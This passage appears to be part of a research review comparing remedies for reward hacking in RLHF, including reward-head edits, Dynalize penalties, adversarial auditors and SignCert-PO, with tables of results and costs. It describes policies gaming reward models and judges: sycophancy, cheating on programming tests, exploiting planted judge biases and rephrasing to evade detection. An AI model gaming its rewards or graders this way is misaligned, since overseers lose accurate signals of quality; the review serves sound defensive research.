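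Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could cause reward hacking if a reward has flat but incorrect maxima, but they did not see this in their experiments and do not know of any such reward. This is reasonable evidence for the settings they tested, where much of the visible hacking relied on odd formatting that a small change could plausibly disrupt. It is weaker evidence about reward models with a broad bias. The harmlessness reward model for HH-RLHF that gave high scores to refusals to discuss yogurt may well have had a flat maximum, although its flatness is unknown. If it did, a small gradient would be misleading, and a developer would have to examine the answers to discover the problem.

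## Can a little new evidence replace the missing data?

A developer who reads the policy's answers can notice faults, such as needless refusals, that the scores alone could not show. Several methods use a small amount of such evidence to make a correction. The evidence may be pairs of answers written to expose a fault, a language model's comments on answers from training, or new human comparisons.

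### Removing a fault from the reward head

For HARVE, Liu and colleagues built their pairs of good and flawed answers around eight faults in legal and compliance advice, including invented court cases and missing caveats. For each reward model, they targeted the three or four faults that misled it most often. The edit then takes four steps:

1. For each targeted fault, keep only the pairs in which the reward model scores the flawed answer higher.
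2. In each of these pairs, subtract the good answer's features from the flawed answer's. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction v for the fault.
3. Compute the matrix P that projects any vector onto the space these directions span.
4. Replace the reward head w with w′ = w − αPw, where α sets the strength of the edit.

Because v lies in the space that P projects onto, the new head satisfies

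w′·v = (1 − α) · w·v

The selection in step 1 guarantees that w·v is positive, so moving along v raises the original score. With α = 1, moving along v no longer changes the score, and with a larger α it lowers the score. Liu and colleagues chose values of α from 1.10 to 2.50, so moving along v lowers the score in every edited reward model. At 2.50, a change along v that used to add 1 point now subtracts 1.5.

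The method needs few examples. It used about 20 training pairs per fault, of which the reward model misjudged nine on average and sometimes only three. It used another 79 pairs to choose α.

Liu and colleagues edited eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. After editing, the models preferred the good answer in 86.2% of new pairs with the targeted faults, up from 62.3%, averaged over the paper's results for the eight models. The paper's introduction gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. The better of two fine-tuning mixtures reached 69.6%, but the fine-tuning used at most 942 pairs and left the reward head frozen, so a more thorough attempt might narrow the gap.

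On faults that the edit did not target, five reward models improved and three got worse by at most 1.9 points. Losses on individual skills could be larger. On the hard questions of RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, one 3-billion-parameter model improved from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited reward model, so it is unknown whether a policy would exploit a different fault.

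Fein and colleagues tested a similar edit on other biases. They removed a direction from the features instead of the head, which has the same effect on the score. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. It did not fix sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The edit could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing other damage.

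HARVE's test pairs could not reveal this problem. In the pairs about agreement, the answer that leans towards the user's view is always the flawed one, so a reward model that penalised all agreement would score perfectly. Similarly, a reward model that favoured caveats everywhere would do well on the pairs about missing caveats. To detect overcorrection, a developer also needs examples in which agreement or certainty is right.

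### Repairing preferences that a small change can reverse

A reward model may rank two answers correctly and then reverse its ranking after a change that preserves their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* produces such reversals in three ways. In the first, GPT-4o rewords the parts of each answer that most affect the score until the ranking flips. The second adds a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. The third uses a reward model poisoned so that a trigger word in the prompt reverses its preferences.

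A sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activations into separate features, helps find what has changed inside the reward model. A small classifier using these features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model distinguished reworded HH-RLHF pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy. With the raw activations, it reached 50.9%, about as good as guessing.

The first repair, feature steering, suppresses the features whose average activation rises most in the altered examples. The second, residual correction, adds a learned amount to each score:

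r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x, y)

Here c is a weighted sum of the normalised autoencoder features plus a constant. The weights are trained so that the better answer scores higher in altered pairs, while c stays near zero in unaltered ones. The table shows how many reversed HH-RLHF pairs each repair put back in the right order. The first two rows are for the Llama reward model and the last is for the poisoned one.

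| Change | Feature steering | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Added warnings and reassurances | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Rewording | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Residual correction barely affected the Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, but steering lowered it from 87% to about 81%. Both repairs did poorly on rewording, which spreads small changes over many words. The developer has to know a weakness well enough to produce examples of it. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, where the policy may find weaknesses that nobody has listed.

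### Writing penalties during training

Dynalize, the method of Baldo and colleagues, looks for faults while the policy is training. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups, along with their reward-model scores and whether their advantages are positive. It looks for bad habits in the answers that training is reinforcing, and describes any it finds as a penalty. A habit must appear in at least two groups, and each round adds at most one penalty to the list.

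A smaller language model then acts as judge and checks every training answer against the whole list. The reward becomes

r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · [ d₁(x, y) + … + d_n(x, y) ]

where dⱼ is 1 if the judge finds habit j in the answer and 0 if not, n is the number of penalties in force at step t, and λ is 0.5. An answer that scores 1.2 and shows three of the habits thus gets −0.3. A penalty lapses when no answer in a sample triggers it any more.

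Since GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, a penalty has no effect if every answer in the group triggers it. If 15 of 16 answers open with the same filler word, the penalty lowers their advantages by only 0.03 each but raises the remaining answer's advantage by 0.47. The penalty therefore works only if the policy sometimes produces an alternative.

Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. They rated counselling on MindEval, which scores simulated conversations from 1 to 6, and stories on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which scores them from 0 to 100.

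| Measure | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model alone | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Dynalize produced better benchmark results but lower reward-model scores. Part of its advantage late in training comes from avoiding the decline. A developer who could identify the best checkpoint from ordinary training and stop there would get 0.30 of the 0.45-point gain in counselling and 2.9 of the 4.8 points in writing.

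GLM 5.2 found 20 habits in the policy's counselling replies, including asking several questions at once, offering menus of options, explaining exercises at length without being asked, and telling clients what they had supposedly just realised. The 15 habits in fiction included fragments of garbled text, repeated epilogues, stakes that grew to a cosmic scale, and villains who changed their minds after a short speech. Many of these habits do little harm once but become tiresome when most answers have them. Accordingly, the largest gain in counselling was in how natural and varied the replies were, from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73.

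GLM 5.2 also graded both benchmarks, so it might have favoured answers without the faults it had identified. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations. Both put Dynalize ahead, by 0.46 and 0.64 points. Only GLM 5.2 graded the writing benchmark.

Dynalize can only react to habits that the policy has already developed. For example, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it did in ordinary training until a penalty for such openings took effect.

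### Retraining the reward model on the discovered faults

Dynalize produces a list of faults and many answers that show them. Developers who have the original preference data could use both to retrain the reward model, which might make the penalties unnecessary. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling, where they had that data.

The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs from answers generated in training. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and was in the top quarter of reward-model scores, while the rejected answer to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and about 30,000 original pairs. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old model.

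A policy trained against the new reward model alone still hacked it. The MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. Using Dynalize with the new reward model, Baldo and colleagues found 15 habits, most of them different from the earlier ones. Many of the earlier habits had made replies too long, but some replies were now too short, such as "Night." at the end of a conversation. Other replies praised clients' remarks about themselves as "really useful".

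The result suggests that access to the original preference pairs is not enough to fix a reward model, even when the developer knows which faults to target.

But the experiment does not show that the original data is worthless. The labels for the new pairs came from the penalties and the old reward model's scores, not from people, so any error the old model made about a high-scoring answer without a listed fault could pass to the new model. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, in one task, and did not try the new pairs without the originals. New human comparisons or several rounds of retraining might have worked better.

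### Training an adversary to find the faults

Another way to find faults is to train a model to exploit them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a "hacker" policy to get high scores from a fixed reward model. At the same time, a small network called the auditor learns to recognise the hacker's tricks from the reward model's features. The hacker also earns reward for escaping detection, so the two improve together. Ordinary policy training then uses the reward

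r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good and γ controls how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, an estimate of 0.9 leaves 81% of the score and an estimate of 0.2 leaves 4%. The scores must be positive for this to work, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

This method still needs the original preference data. The auditor's examples of good answers are the preferred answers in that data, and the rule that selects examples of hacking compares each candidate with the original pair. A developer might substitute other approved answers, but the experiments did not test this.

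Ordinary PPO raised the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy gave way to mistaken users from 34.1% to 67.6% of test cases. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers lowered this to 43.1%, and the auditor lowered it to 36.4%. For cheating on programming tests, the rates were 56.9% with PPO, 32.3% after retraining and 18.4% with the auditor. Retraining clearly helped against the faults it targeted, which is compatible with the counselling experiment, where new faults appeared elsewhere.

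A developer may have a finished policy but neither the preference data nor the reward model. For this case, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a new reward function to distinguish the policy's answers from those of the model it started from. The function learns what training rewarded, including the mistakes, and its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder splits the function's score into contributions from separate features, and a small set of known hacked answers shows which contributions are unusually high. Further training then removes or penalises those contributions. The method still needs someone to recognise the hacked answers.

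### Asking people about current answers

New human comparisons can teach a reward model about quality in general, including faults that nobody has described. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) starts without any preference data and collects comparisons while training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small heads on the reward model predicts which answer in each pair a person would choose, and the labeller sees the pair on which these predictions vary most. The method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts.

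With fewer than 20,000 such choices, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. At least in this experiment, then, labels collected this way can replace a much larger old dataset. The choices came from a larger reward model trained on human feedback, and that model also judged the final policies, so the experiment could not show what would happen if labellers made systematic mistakes. Labellers would also have to keep pace with training, since 20,000 choices in batches of 64 means more than 300 rounds.

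*AERO* (2026) reduces the number of human labels needed by requesting them only when an ensemble of reward models disagrees. When the models agree, it uses their prediction to train the policy but never the reward models themselves, since that would reinforce their own mistakes. This precaution does not help with an error that all the models share, because they would agree and no human label would be requested.

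### When the judge makes mistakes

Dynalize relies on a language model to detect listed faults in answers. Suppose this judge detects a fault in 90% of the answers that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. With λ = 0.5, the average deduction is 0.45 points for answers with the fault and 0.05 for the others, so the effective penalty is 0.40 instead of 0.50. Random errors of this kind only weaken the penalty. The fault will persist if the reward model overrates it by more than 0.40.

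Systematic errors are more serious because the policy can learn to exploit them. If the judge recognises stacked questions only by their two question marks, the policy can join the questions into one sentence to avoid detection. However, the judge in Dynalize can only subtract from the reward model's score, so an answer that fools it gets at most that score. This limit doesn't apply when a judge supplies the entire reward.

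*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied judges of that second kind, which grade answers against a written list of criteria. Stronger judges gave less credit for unmet criteria, but they could not make up for important qualities missing from the list. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that on a medical task with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges that did not use the list preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Dynalize can add faults to its list during training, but only those its language model recognises.

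A judge's error rate on a fixed test does not show which errors a policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a way to study this by planting known biases in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

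Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore measures how often the starting policy uses each known trick and how often the judge accepts it. Together, these measurements predicted which trick the policy would exploit first. The tricks appeared in only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 answers, so a developer who read a few hundred answers before training would probably have seen none.

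## What is lost when the preference data is missing?

SignCert-PO and the Laplace approximation can identify different scores as reliable even when applied to the same reward head. SignCert-PO assumes that the head could be equally wrong in every feature direction, while the Laplace approximation uses the training pairs to estimate where a large error is plausible. A developer who has only the finished reward model has to rely on SignCert-PO's assumption, and how much they lose by not having the training pairs depends on how inaccurate that assumption is.

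### What the data adds to the uncertainty set

Suppose a reward model has two features and a head w = (1, 1), and the curvature matrix is H = diag(100, 1). The training pairs then determine the two weights with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, respectively. Two answers from different groups deviate from their group means by (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each answer has an advantage of 2 and a deviation of length 2, so SignCert-PO gives both a radius Δ of 1.

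When the preference data is available, the ellipsoid based on H replaces the ball of plausible heads. The radius is then z = |A|/s, the number of standard deviations between the advantage and zero, where s is the standard deviation of the advantage under the Laplace approximation. The probability that the advantage has the wrong sign is Φ(−z). The table also gives the weights that the two versions assign with ε = 0.5.

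| | Answer deviating by (2, 0) | Answer deviating by (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 2 | 2 |
| Radius without the data | 1 | 1 |
| Weight without the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the advantage | 0.2 | 2 |
| Radius with the data | 10 | 1 |
| Weight with the data | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a wrong sign | almost 0 | 16% |

Only the data exposes the second answer as doubtful.

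How much this matters depends on how unevenly the data covers the features. If c₁ is the smallest curvature of H in any direction and c₂ the largest, then

√c₁ · Δ ≤ z ≤ √c₂ · Δ

When c₁ and c₂ are equal, z is a fixed multiple of Δ, so both versions rank the answers identically and nothing is lost by not having the data. In the example, z can be anywhere between Δ and 10Δ. Real data may be much less even, because thousands of pairs may contribute curvature to one direction, while a direction that no training pair covers has only the constant λ. But unevenness does harm only in directions in which the policy's answers differ.

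The noise tests of SignCert-PO's radius do not show whether the ball is a good substitute for the ellipsoid. Ono and colleagues added noise of equal size in every direction within each block of the reward model's weights, so the tests rely on the same assumption as the ball. When they repeated the whole-model test at checkpoints throughout training, the correlation between the radius and the stability of the sign stayed about the same, so the radius still predicts robustness to undirected noise after the policy has changed. The tests do not show whether the radius also identifies scores with little support in the data.

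Even H would not reveal every error, since it ignores which answers people preferred and covers only the head.

Running SignCert-PO once with the ball and once with the ellipsoid would measure the loss most cleanly. Ono and colleagues derive the ellipsoid version but report no training runs with it. Their experiments instead compare SignCert-PO with methods that use the preference data in quite different ways.

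### Methods with and without the data

Three of the competing methods depend on the preference data at some stage. The first is an ensemble of three reward models, scored as their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The second, BSPO, avoids tokens that are improbable under the preference data, and the third, AdvPO, trains against the worst plausible head. The table gives final win rates against reference answers, in percent, as judged by the gold model.

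| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
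| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns, although it is the only one of the four remedies that never uses the preference data. Its two largest leads are 13 points over AdvPO with Pythia 1B and 10 points over the ensemble with Qwen2.5 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. The other three leads are between 1 and 3 points, and in those columns the standard deviation of SignCert-PO's results across runs was 0.8 to 4.2 points. In a single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, SignCert-PO reached 89.0% and ordinary GRPO 87.3%.

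On AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5 3B, the best method ended only 3 points above the reference policy. Ordinary GRPO made the policy worse, so much of SignCert-PO's benefit there came from avoiding that damage.

The exception is Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where BSPO reached 78.3% and SignCert-PO 66.0%, both averaged over three runs with standard deviations below 2 points. SignCert-PO did not beat ordinary GRPO, which scored 66.9%. BSPO's lead is the table's best evidence that the preference data can contain useful information that the head and features lack. One possible reason, which Ono and colleagues do not test, is that the policy exploited the reward model through unfamiliar wording, which BSPO's token predictor can detect even when the sign of the advantage looks robust.

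BSPO was also unreliable. A developer who kept the preference data in order to use BSPO would have gained 11 points over ordinary GRPO in one setting but lost 27 with Qwen2.5 3B on summaries. On AlpacaFarm, BSPO left both policies worse than the reference policy.

The ensemble did worst with Pythia 1B, where its policy ended well below the reference policy. One of its summaries, about how to turn down a girl, was mostly the word "help". Its members had 410 million parameters each, so three together were about as large as the single reward model the other methods used. Three members of 1 billion parameters each gave 5.9%, so size does not seem to have been the problem.

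Someone who has the preference pairs can also skip the reward model and use DPO. With Pythia 1B on summaries, DPO's final win rate was 49.2%, slightly above AdvPO and 11 points below SignCert-PO. Its win rate peaked at 52.3% during training.

### Using the data as well

Ono and colleagues also combined SignCert-PO with OCRM, which retrains the reward model on reweighted old pairs, and tested the combination with Pythia 1B on summaries.

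| Training | Without OCRM | With OCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 21.0% | 57.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.3% |

OCRM raised ordinary GRPO's win rate by almost 37 points but SignCert-PO's by only 2.3. The two methods seem to prevent largely the same collapse, since their gains would probably add up more if they corrected separate errors. Once SignCert-PO has prevented that collapse, the old pairs contribute little more.

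Each OCRM result comes from a single run, while the results without OCRM are averages of three. SignCert-PO's standard deviation was 2.0 points, so the combination may not be better than SignCert-PO alone. The OCRM runs may also have been shorter, since they lasted for 300,000 sampled answers and the batch settings listed for the main experiments imply about 512,000. Ordinary GRPO collapsed late in training, so a longer run gave it more opportunity to collapse.

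The 57.6% may also overstate what the data contributed. Much of the improvement from the original version of OCRM seems to come from moving the KL reference, which requires no preference pairs. If the runs with GRPO also moved the reference, a developer without the data could gain some of the 37 points.

### How far to trust the comparison

These experiments used mostly small policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The reward models in the main comparison were the same size as the policy or, in the ensembles, smaller. Larger reward models may make fewer of the errors that SignCert-PO corrects. Pythia 1B's reward model lost accuracy much faster during training than Pythia 2.8B's, although the two started out about equally accurate.

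A gold model, rather than people, labelled every pair and judged the results: an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork for the two smallest policies, and GPT-4.1 nano for the larger ones. Because the judge changes along with policy size, differences between the table's columns can't be attributed to size alone. Within a column, the choice of judge seems to matter less. Ono and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, which is unrelated to the other models, judge the Pythia 1B summaries again. It gave SignCert-PO 43.7%, AdvPO 25.1%, BSPO 21.9%, ordinary GRPO 13.3% and the ensemble 3.5%. The order of the methods did not change.

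A second judge can reveal a quirk of the first, but the preferences still don't come from people. With real labels, a developer who had the preference pairs could check them for mistakes and for cues that labellers overrated. The comparison leaves out this use of the data, and a simulation without labelling errors cannot measure how much the pairs would help with it. Having the original pairs does not guarantee success, as the failed retraining in the counselling experiment showed.

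The gold score also measures quality only roughly. When asked for the seven most iconic places in Colorado, the policy trained with SignCert-PO listed seven names with no details, including "Denver" and "Rocky Mountains". The gold model scored this list above the reference answer, which named specific sights and gave their locations.

Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO and wrote their own versions, so these methods' weak results may partly reflect differences from the originals. They also tried only three values for BSPO's main setting and four for AdvPO's, compared with six for SignCert-PO's. This slightly favours SignCert-PO, though a finer search might not close a 13-point gap.

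The results for the ensemble and BSPO in the last four columns, and for AdvPO on summaries with the two larger policies, each come from a single run. Single-run results can mislead. An earlier version of the paper reported 46.9% from one run of ordinary GRPO with Qwen2.5 3B on AlpacaFarm, but the average of three runs is 42.3%. With Pythia 2.8B on summaries, the figure fell from 68.0% to 63.6%. Both drops are larger than SignCert-PO's lead over the next-best method in three columns.

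### The same baseline at 21% and at 62%

Ordinary GRPO with Pythia 1B scored 21.0% on summaries in this comparison. In the gradient regularization study, Ackermann and colleagues report 62.2% for ordinary GRPO with a tuned KL penalty on the same task, with the same policy and gold models. The two studies share three authors, but their setups differ in several respects.

| | Ono and colleagues | Ackermann and colleagues |
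|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, win rate | 15.7% | 17.8% |
| DPO, win rate | 49.2% | 45.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO, win rate | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| Preference pairs | 116,000 | 278,496 |
| KL coefficients tried | 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Sampling temperature in training | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |

The policies started at almost the same level, and DPO, which uses no separate reward model, gave similar results in both studies. The gap therefore arises when GRPO trains the policy against the reward model.

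The amount of preference data is the best-supported explanation. When Ono and colleagues generated five times as many preference pairs and chose a new KL coefficient, ordinary GRPO reached 63.3% in a single run, about the same as in the other study. This 42-point gain is slightly larger than the 39 points that SignCert-PO added with the original reward model. At least for this policy, training the reward model on more comparisons helped as much as the best remedy applied afterwards, but someone who receives a finished reward model cannot make that improvement.

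The KL penalty may also have contributed to the collapse. Ono and colleagues selected a coefficient of 0.01 for ordinary GRPO, and the next value they tried was 0.1. All the values in the other study's search lie between these two. In the OCRM study, Ackermann and colleagues also used a value in this range, 0.05, for ordinary PPO and later found 0.03 slightly better, although coefficients for PPO and GRPO are not directly comparable. A setting between 0.01 and 0.1 might have prevented some of the collapse. SignCert-PO also needs the penalty, since its gold score collapsed along with that of ordinary GRPO at a coefficient of 0.001.

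The higher sampling temperature makes the policy sample unlikely words more often during training, which may have helped it find answers that the reward model overrates. The lower learning rate is a less plausible cause, since smaller steps should delay reward hacking. Group size does not explain the gap, because ordinary GRPO scored 26.2% with groups of four and 23.2% with groups of 16. Much of the gap comes from the late collapse, since ordinary GRPO peaked about 6 points below the other study's result in the comparison with SignCert-PO.

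Win rates from the two studies therefore can't be ranked together. SignCert-PO's 60.0% with Pythia 1B is lower than the 62.2% that ordinary GRPO reached in the other study, and BSPO's 78.3% with Qwen2.5 1.5B is lower than ordinary GRPO's 82.5% there. These differences don't show that either method does harm. The 78.1% for reference resets and the 60.0% for SignCert-PO also don't show that resets are better, because the reward models were trained on different amounts of data.

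Comparing gains over the baseline instead of final scores does not solve the problem, because the measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. A remedy for reward hacking can add more when ordinary training fails badly. With Pythia 1B on summaries, OCRM gained about 11 points over PPO in the original study by Ackermann and colleagues. In the comparison with SignCert-PO, it gained more than three times as much over GRPO, yet the final policy was 16 points worse.

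SignCert-PO's largest lead has the same weakness, because it comes from the column in which ordinary GRPO collapsed most. With five times as many pairs, its lead over ordinary GRPO shrank to less than 5 points. Ono and colleagues did not repeat BSPO, AdvPO or the ensemble with the larger datasets, so the comparison between SignCert-PO and methods that use the preference data covers only the case where that data is scarce.

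## How do data access and cost decide the choice?

SignCert-PO is effective, needs no preference data, and adds almost no computing time. However, developers who can download the original preference pairs have less reason to avoid methods that use them, and a method that adds little computing time per step may still need many trial runs before it works.

### How often the preference data is missing

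Ono and colleagues claim that users of third-party reward models often lack the preference training data. They cite two papers but don't count how often this happens, and recent open reward models differ in whether users can get the data.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks they used. They trained the models on 26 million pairs selected from a collection of 40 million, but the paper doesn't announce a release of the pairs. On the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) page at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, one reader asked whether the collection would become public and another supported the request. Skywork AI's code page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* links to all eight models but to no dataset, although the company may have shared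 the data elsewhere.

The raw material is easier to find because the pairs came from more than 40 public sources, but outsiders lack the selection and the corrected labels, which matter a great deal. In a test with an early version of the collection, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve their reward model, while adding selected pairs kept improving it. A developer who gathered pairs from the same sources therefore could not expect to train an equally good model.

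The raw pairs might still be good enough to compute AdvPO's matrix M, which does not depend on which answer people preferred. An M computed from all 40 million pairs would include answers the reward model never learned from, so some scores would look better supported than they are. A developer would have to test whether this matters.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on 130,000 samples, drawn mainly from UltraFeedback and a public Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs. The two datasets total about 140,000 pairs, so an outsider could assemble nearly the same training set but would have to guess which pairs to leave out.

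For creative writing, Baldo and colleagues took the prompts and the reward model from LitBench, a published dataset and benchmark. For counselling, they used a proprietary reward model and trained the policy on a private set of 10,000 conversation samples.

These few examples suggest that the data is often only partly missing, and that the missing part may be the careful human work. They are too few to show how often the data is missing.

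### Licences and privacy

Even public preference data may come with conditions. *PerSPL* (2026) lists the licences of four datasets.

| Dataset | Licence |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with attribution |
| PersonalLLM | CC BY 4.0 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Modified MIT licence for the human feedback, CC BY 4.0 for the posts |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | CC BY 4.0 for users' prompts, CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial use only) for the models' answers |

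Chatbot Arena also restricts access, and its terms forbid attempts to identify users.

The licence for a reward model's weights can be more permissive than the licence for its data. Skywork AI allows commercial use of its four Qwen3-based reward models under the Apache 2.0 licence, while the Llama-based ones follow Meta's community licences. A company might therefore be free to use a reward model in a product but not the answers it was trained on. It would need legal advice before using those answers to compute M.

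Some data must stay private even if its owner would like to share it. To protect patients, Baldo and colleagues anonymised their real counselling conversations and will not publish them. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent that its use relied on. The regulation also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Preference data often contains conversations with real users, so a developer may lose preference pairs before the next training run.

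### What the remedies add to a training run

Ono and colleagues measured the time per training step on eight GPUs, averaged over three runs on Reddit summaries. The last column multiplies the Pythia figures by the 2,000 steps of a full run.

| Method | Pythia 1B, seconds per step | Qwen2.5 1.5B, seconds per step | Pythia 1B, hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 7.54 | 10.67 | 4.2 |
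| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 7.48 | 10.76 | 4.2 |
| BSPO | 9.92 | 13.37 | 5.5 |
| AdvPO | 10.93 | 16.32 | 6.1 |
| SignCert-PO | 7.47 | 10.78 | 4.2 |

SignCert-PO and the ensemble stay within about 1% of ordinary GRPO, a negligible difference. BSPO adds 32% overhead for Pythia and 25% for Qwen2.5, while AdvPO adds 45% and 53%. More efficient code might narrow these gaps.

The ensemble needs little memory and compute only because its members are small. At two bytes per parameter, a full-sized reward model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so five of them take up 80 gigabytes before the policy is loaded. Each member also needs its own training run.

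AdvPO also needs a pass through the preference data to compute M, and the table leaves out this computation. The smallest dataset in these experiments has 116,000 pairs, or 232,000 answers, while the reward model scores about 512,000 answers in a full Pythia run. By this rough comparison, computing M for this dataset takes less than half as much scoring as one run, and no text generation. For the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, it would take about 100 times as much scoring as the run. Using a random 1% of the pairs would reduce the scoring, but it would miss many of the rare answers that determine which directions in feature space look uncertain.

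OCRM retrains the reward model during the run, which made training 19% longer in the summarisation experiments. AdvPO adds more time, but the two figures come from different algorithms and are only roughly comparable.

Gradient regularization more than doubles the time for a policy update but barely slows training overall. In experiments on mathematics problems with eight GPUs, Ackermann and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds per update without it and 150 with it. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the two stages together became about 1% slower. The slowdown would be larger for tasks with very short answers. Gradient regularization can also replace the KL penalty, in which case the developer no longer has to keep the reference policy in memory. Reference resets take more compute because they need many more training steps.

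Length calibration takes the least compute of the remedies. Huang and colleagues calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. At that rate, the 512,000 scores from a Pythia run would take less than a minute.

A judge that reads every answer requires much more computation. In the Dynalize experiments, a language model as large as the policy judged 512 answers at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 answers per run. Baldo and colleagues limited the computation by having the judge check all penalties in a single pass, and the larger model that writes the penalties runs in the background. They acknowledge that the judge adds computation but do not say how much time it takes. When they trained on conversations with up to four replies, the judge had to check every reply.

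### What new labels cost

Human comparisons usually cost more than any of this computation. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, describe them as expensive and slow to collect, though without giving a price. Their method, LENS, stretches a small dataset instead of adding to it:

1. A language model turns each preferred and rejected answer into a vector.
2. A small network learns to compress these vectors to a few numbers and to expand them again.
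3. Adding random noise to the compressed numbers and expanding the result gives new vectors that resemble the old ones.
4. A reward model learns from pairs that combine old and new vectors.

LENS creates new pairs without generating text, so Tao and colleagues could produce them 18 times as fast as with a method that generates and labels new answers. They started from 1,000 human-labelled pairs. They prove that a new pair keeps the order of the original pair as long as the original gap in quality is large compared with the noise and the compression error, so close comparisons can flip. LENS also copies any wrong label into the new pairs, and it adds no information about answers unlike the old ones, even though a policy moves towards such answers.

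The care that goes into each label can matter more than the number of labels. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of answer pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer would need, and by 3.2 points when they also followed a detailed protocol and could use search engines and language models. In a related test, selection by language models alone added only 0.1 points. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to buy fewer labels and give annotators more time for each.

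### The evaluation that every method needs

Methods that work without preference data still need a trusted evaluation to choose their settings, and a poor choice can remove the whole benefit. For Pythia 1B with the smallest dataset, SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary GRPO at q = 0.1. Pythia did best at q = 0.4, but with that value Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse than it did with ordinary GRPO.

The search also takes computing time. Six Pythia runs with SignCert-PO, one for each value of q, take about 25 hours on eight GPUs. Four runs with AdvPO, one for each of its settings, take about 24 hours. SignCert-PO is faster per run, but it loses that advantage if it needs more trials. Because of limited computing time, Ono and colleagues used a fixed KL coefficient for the two larger policies in their main comparison instead of testing several.

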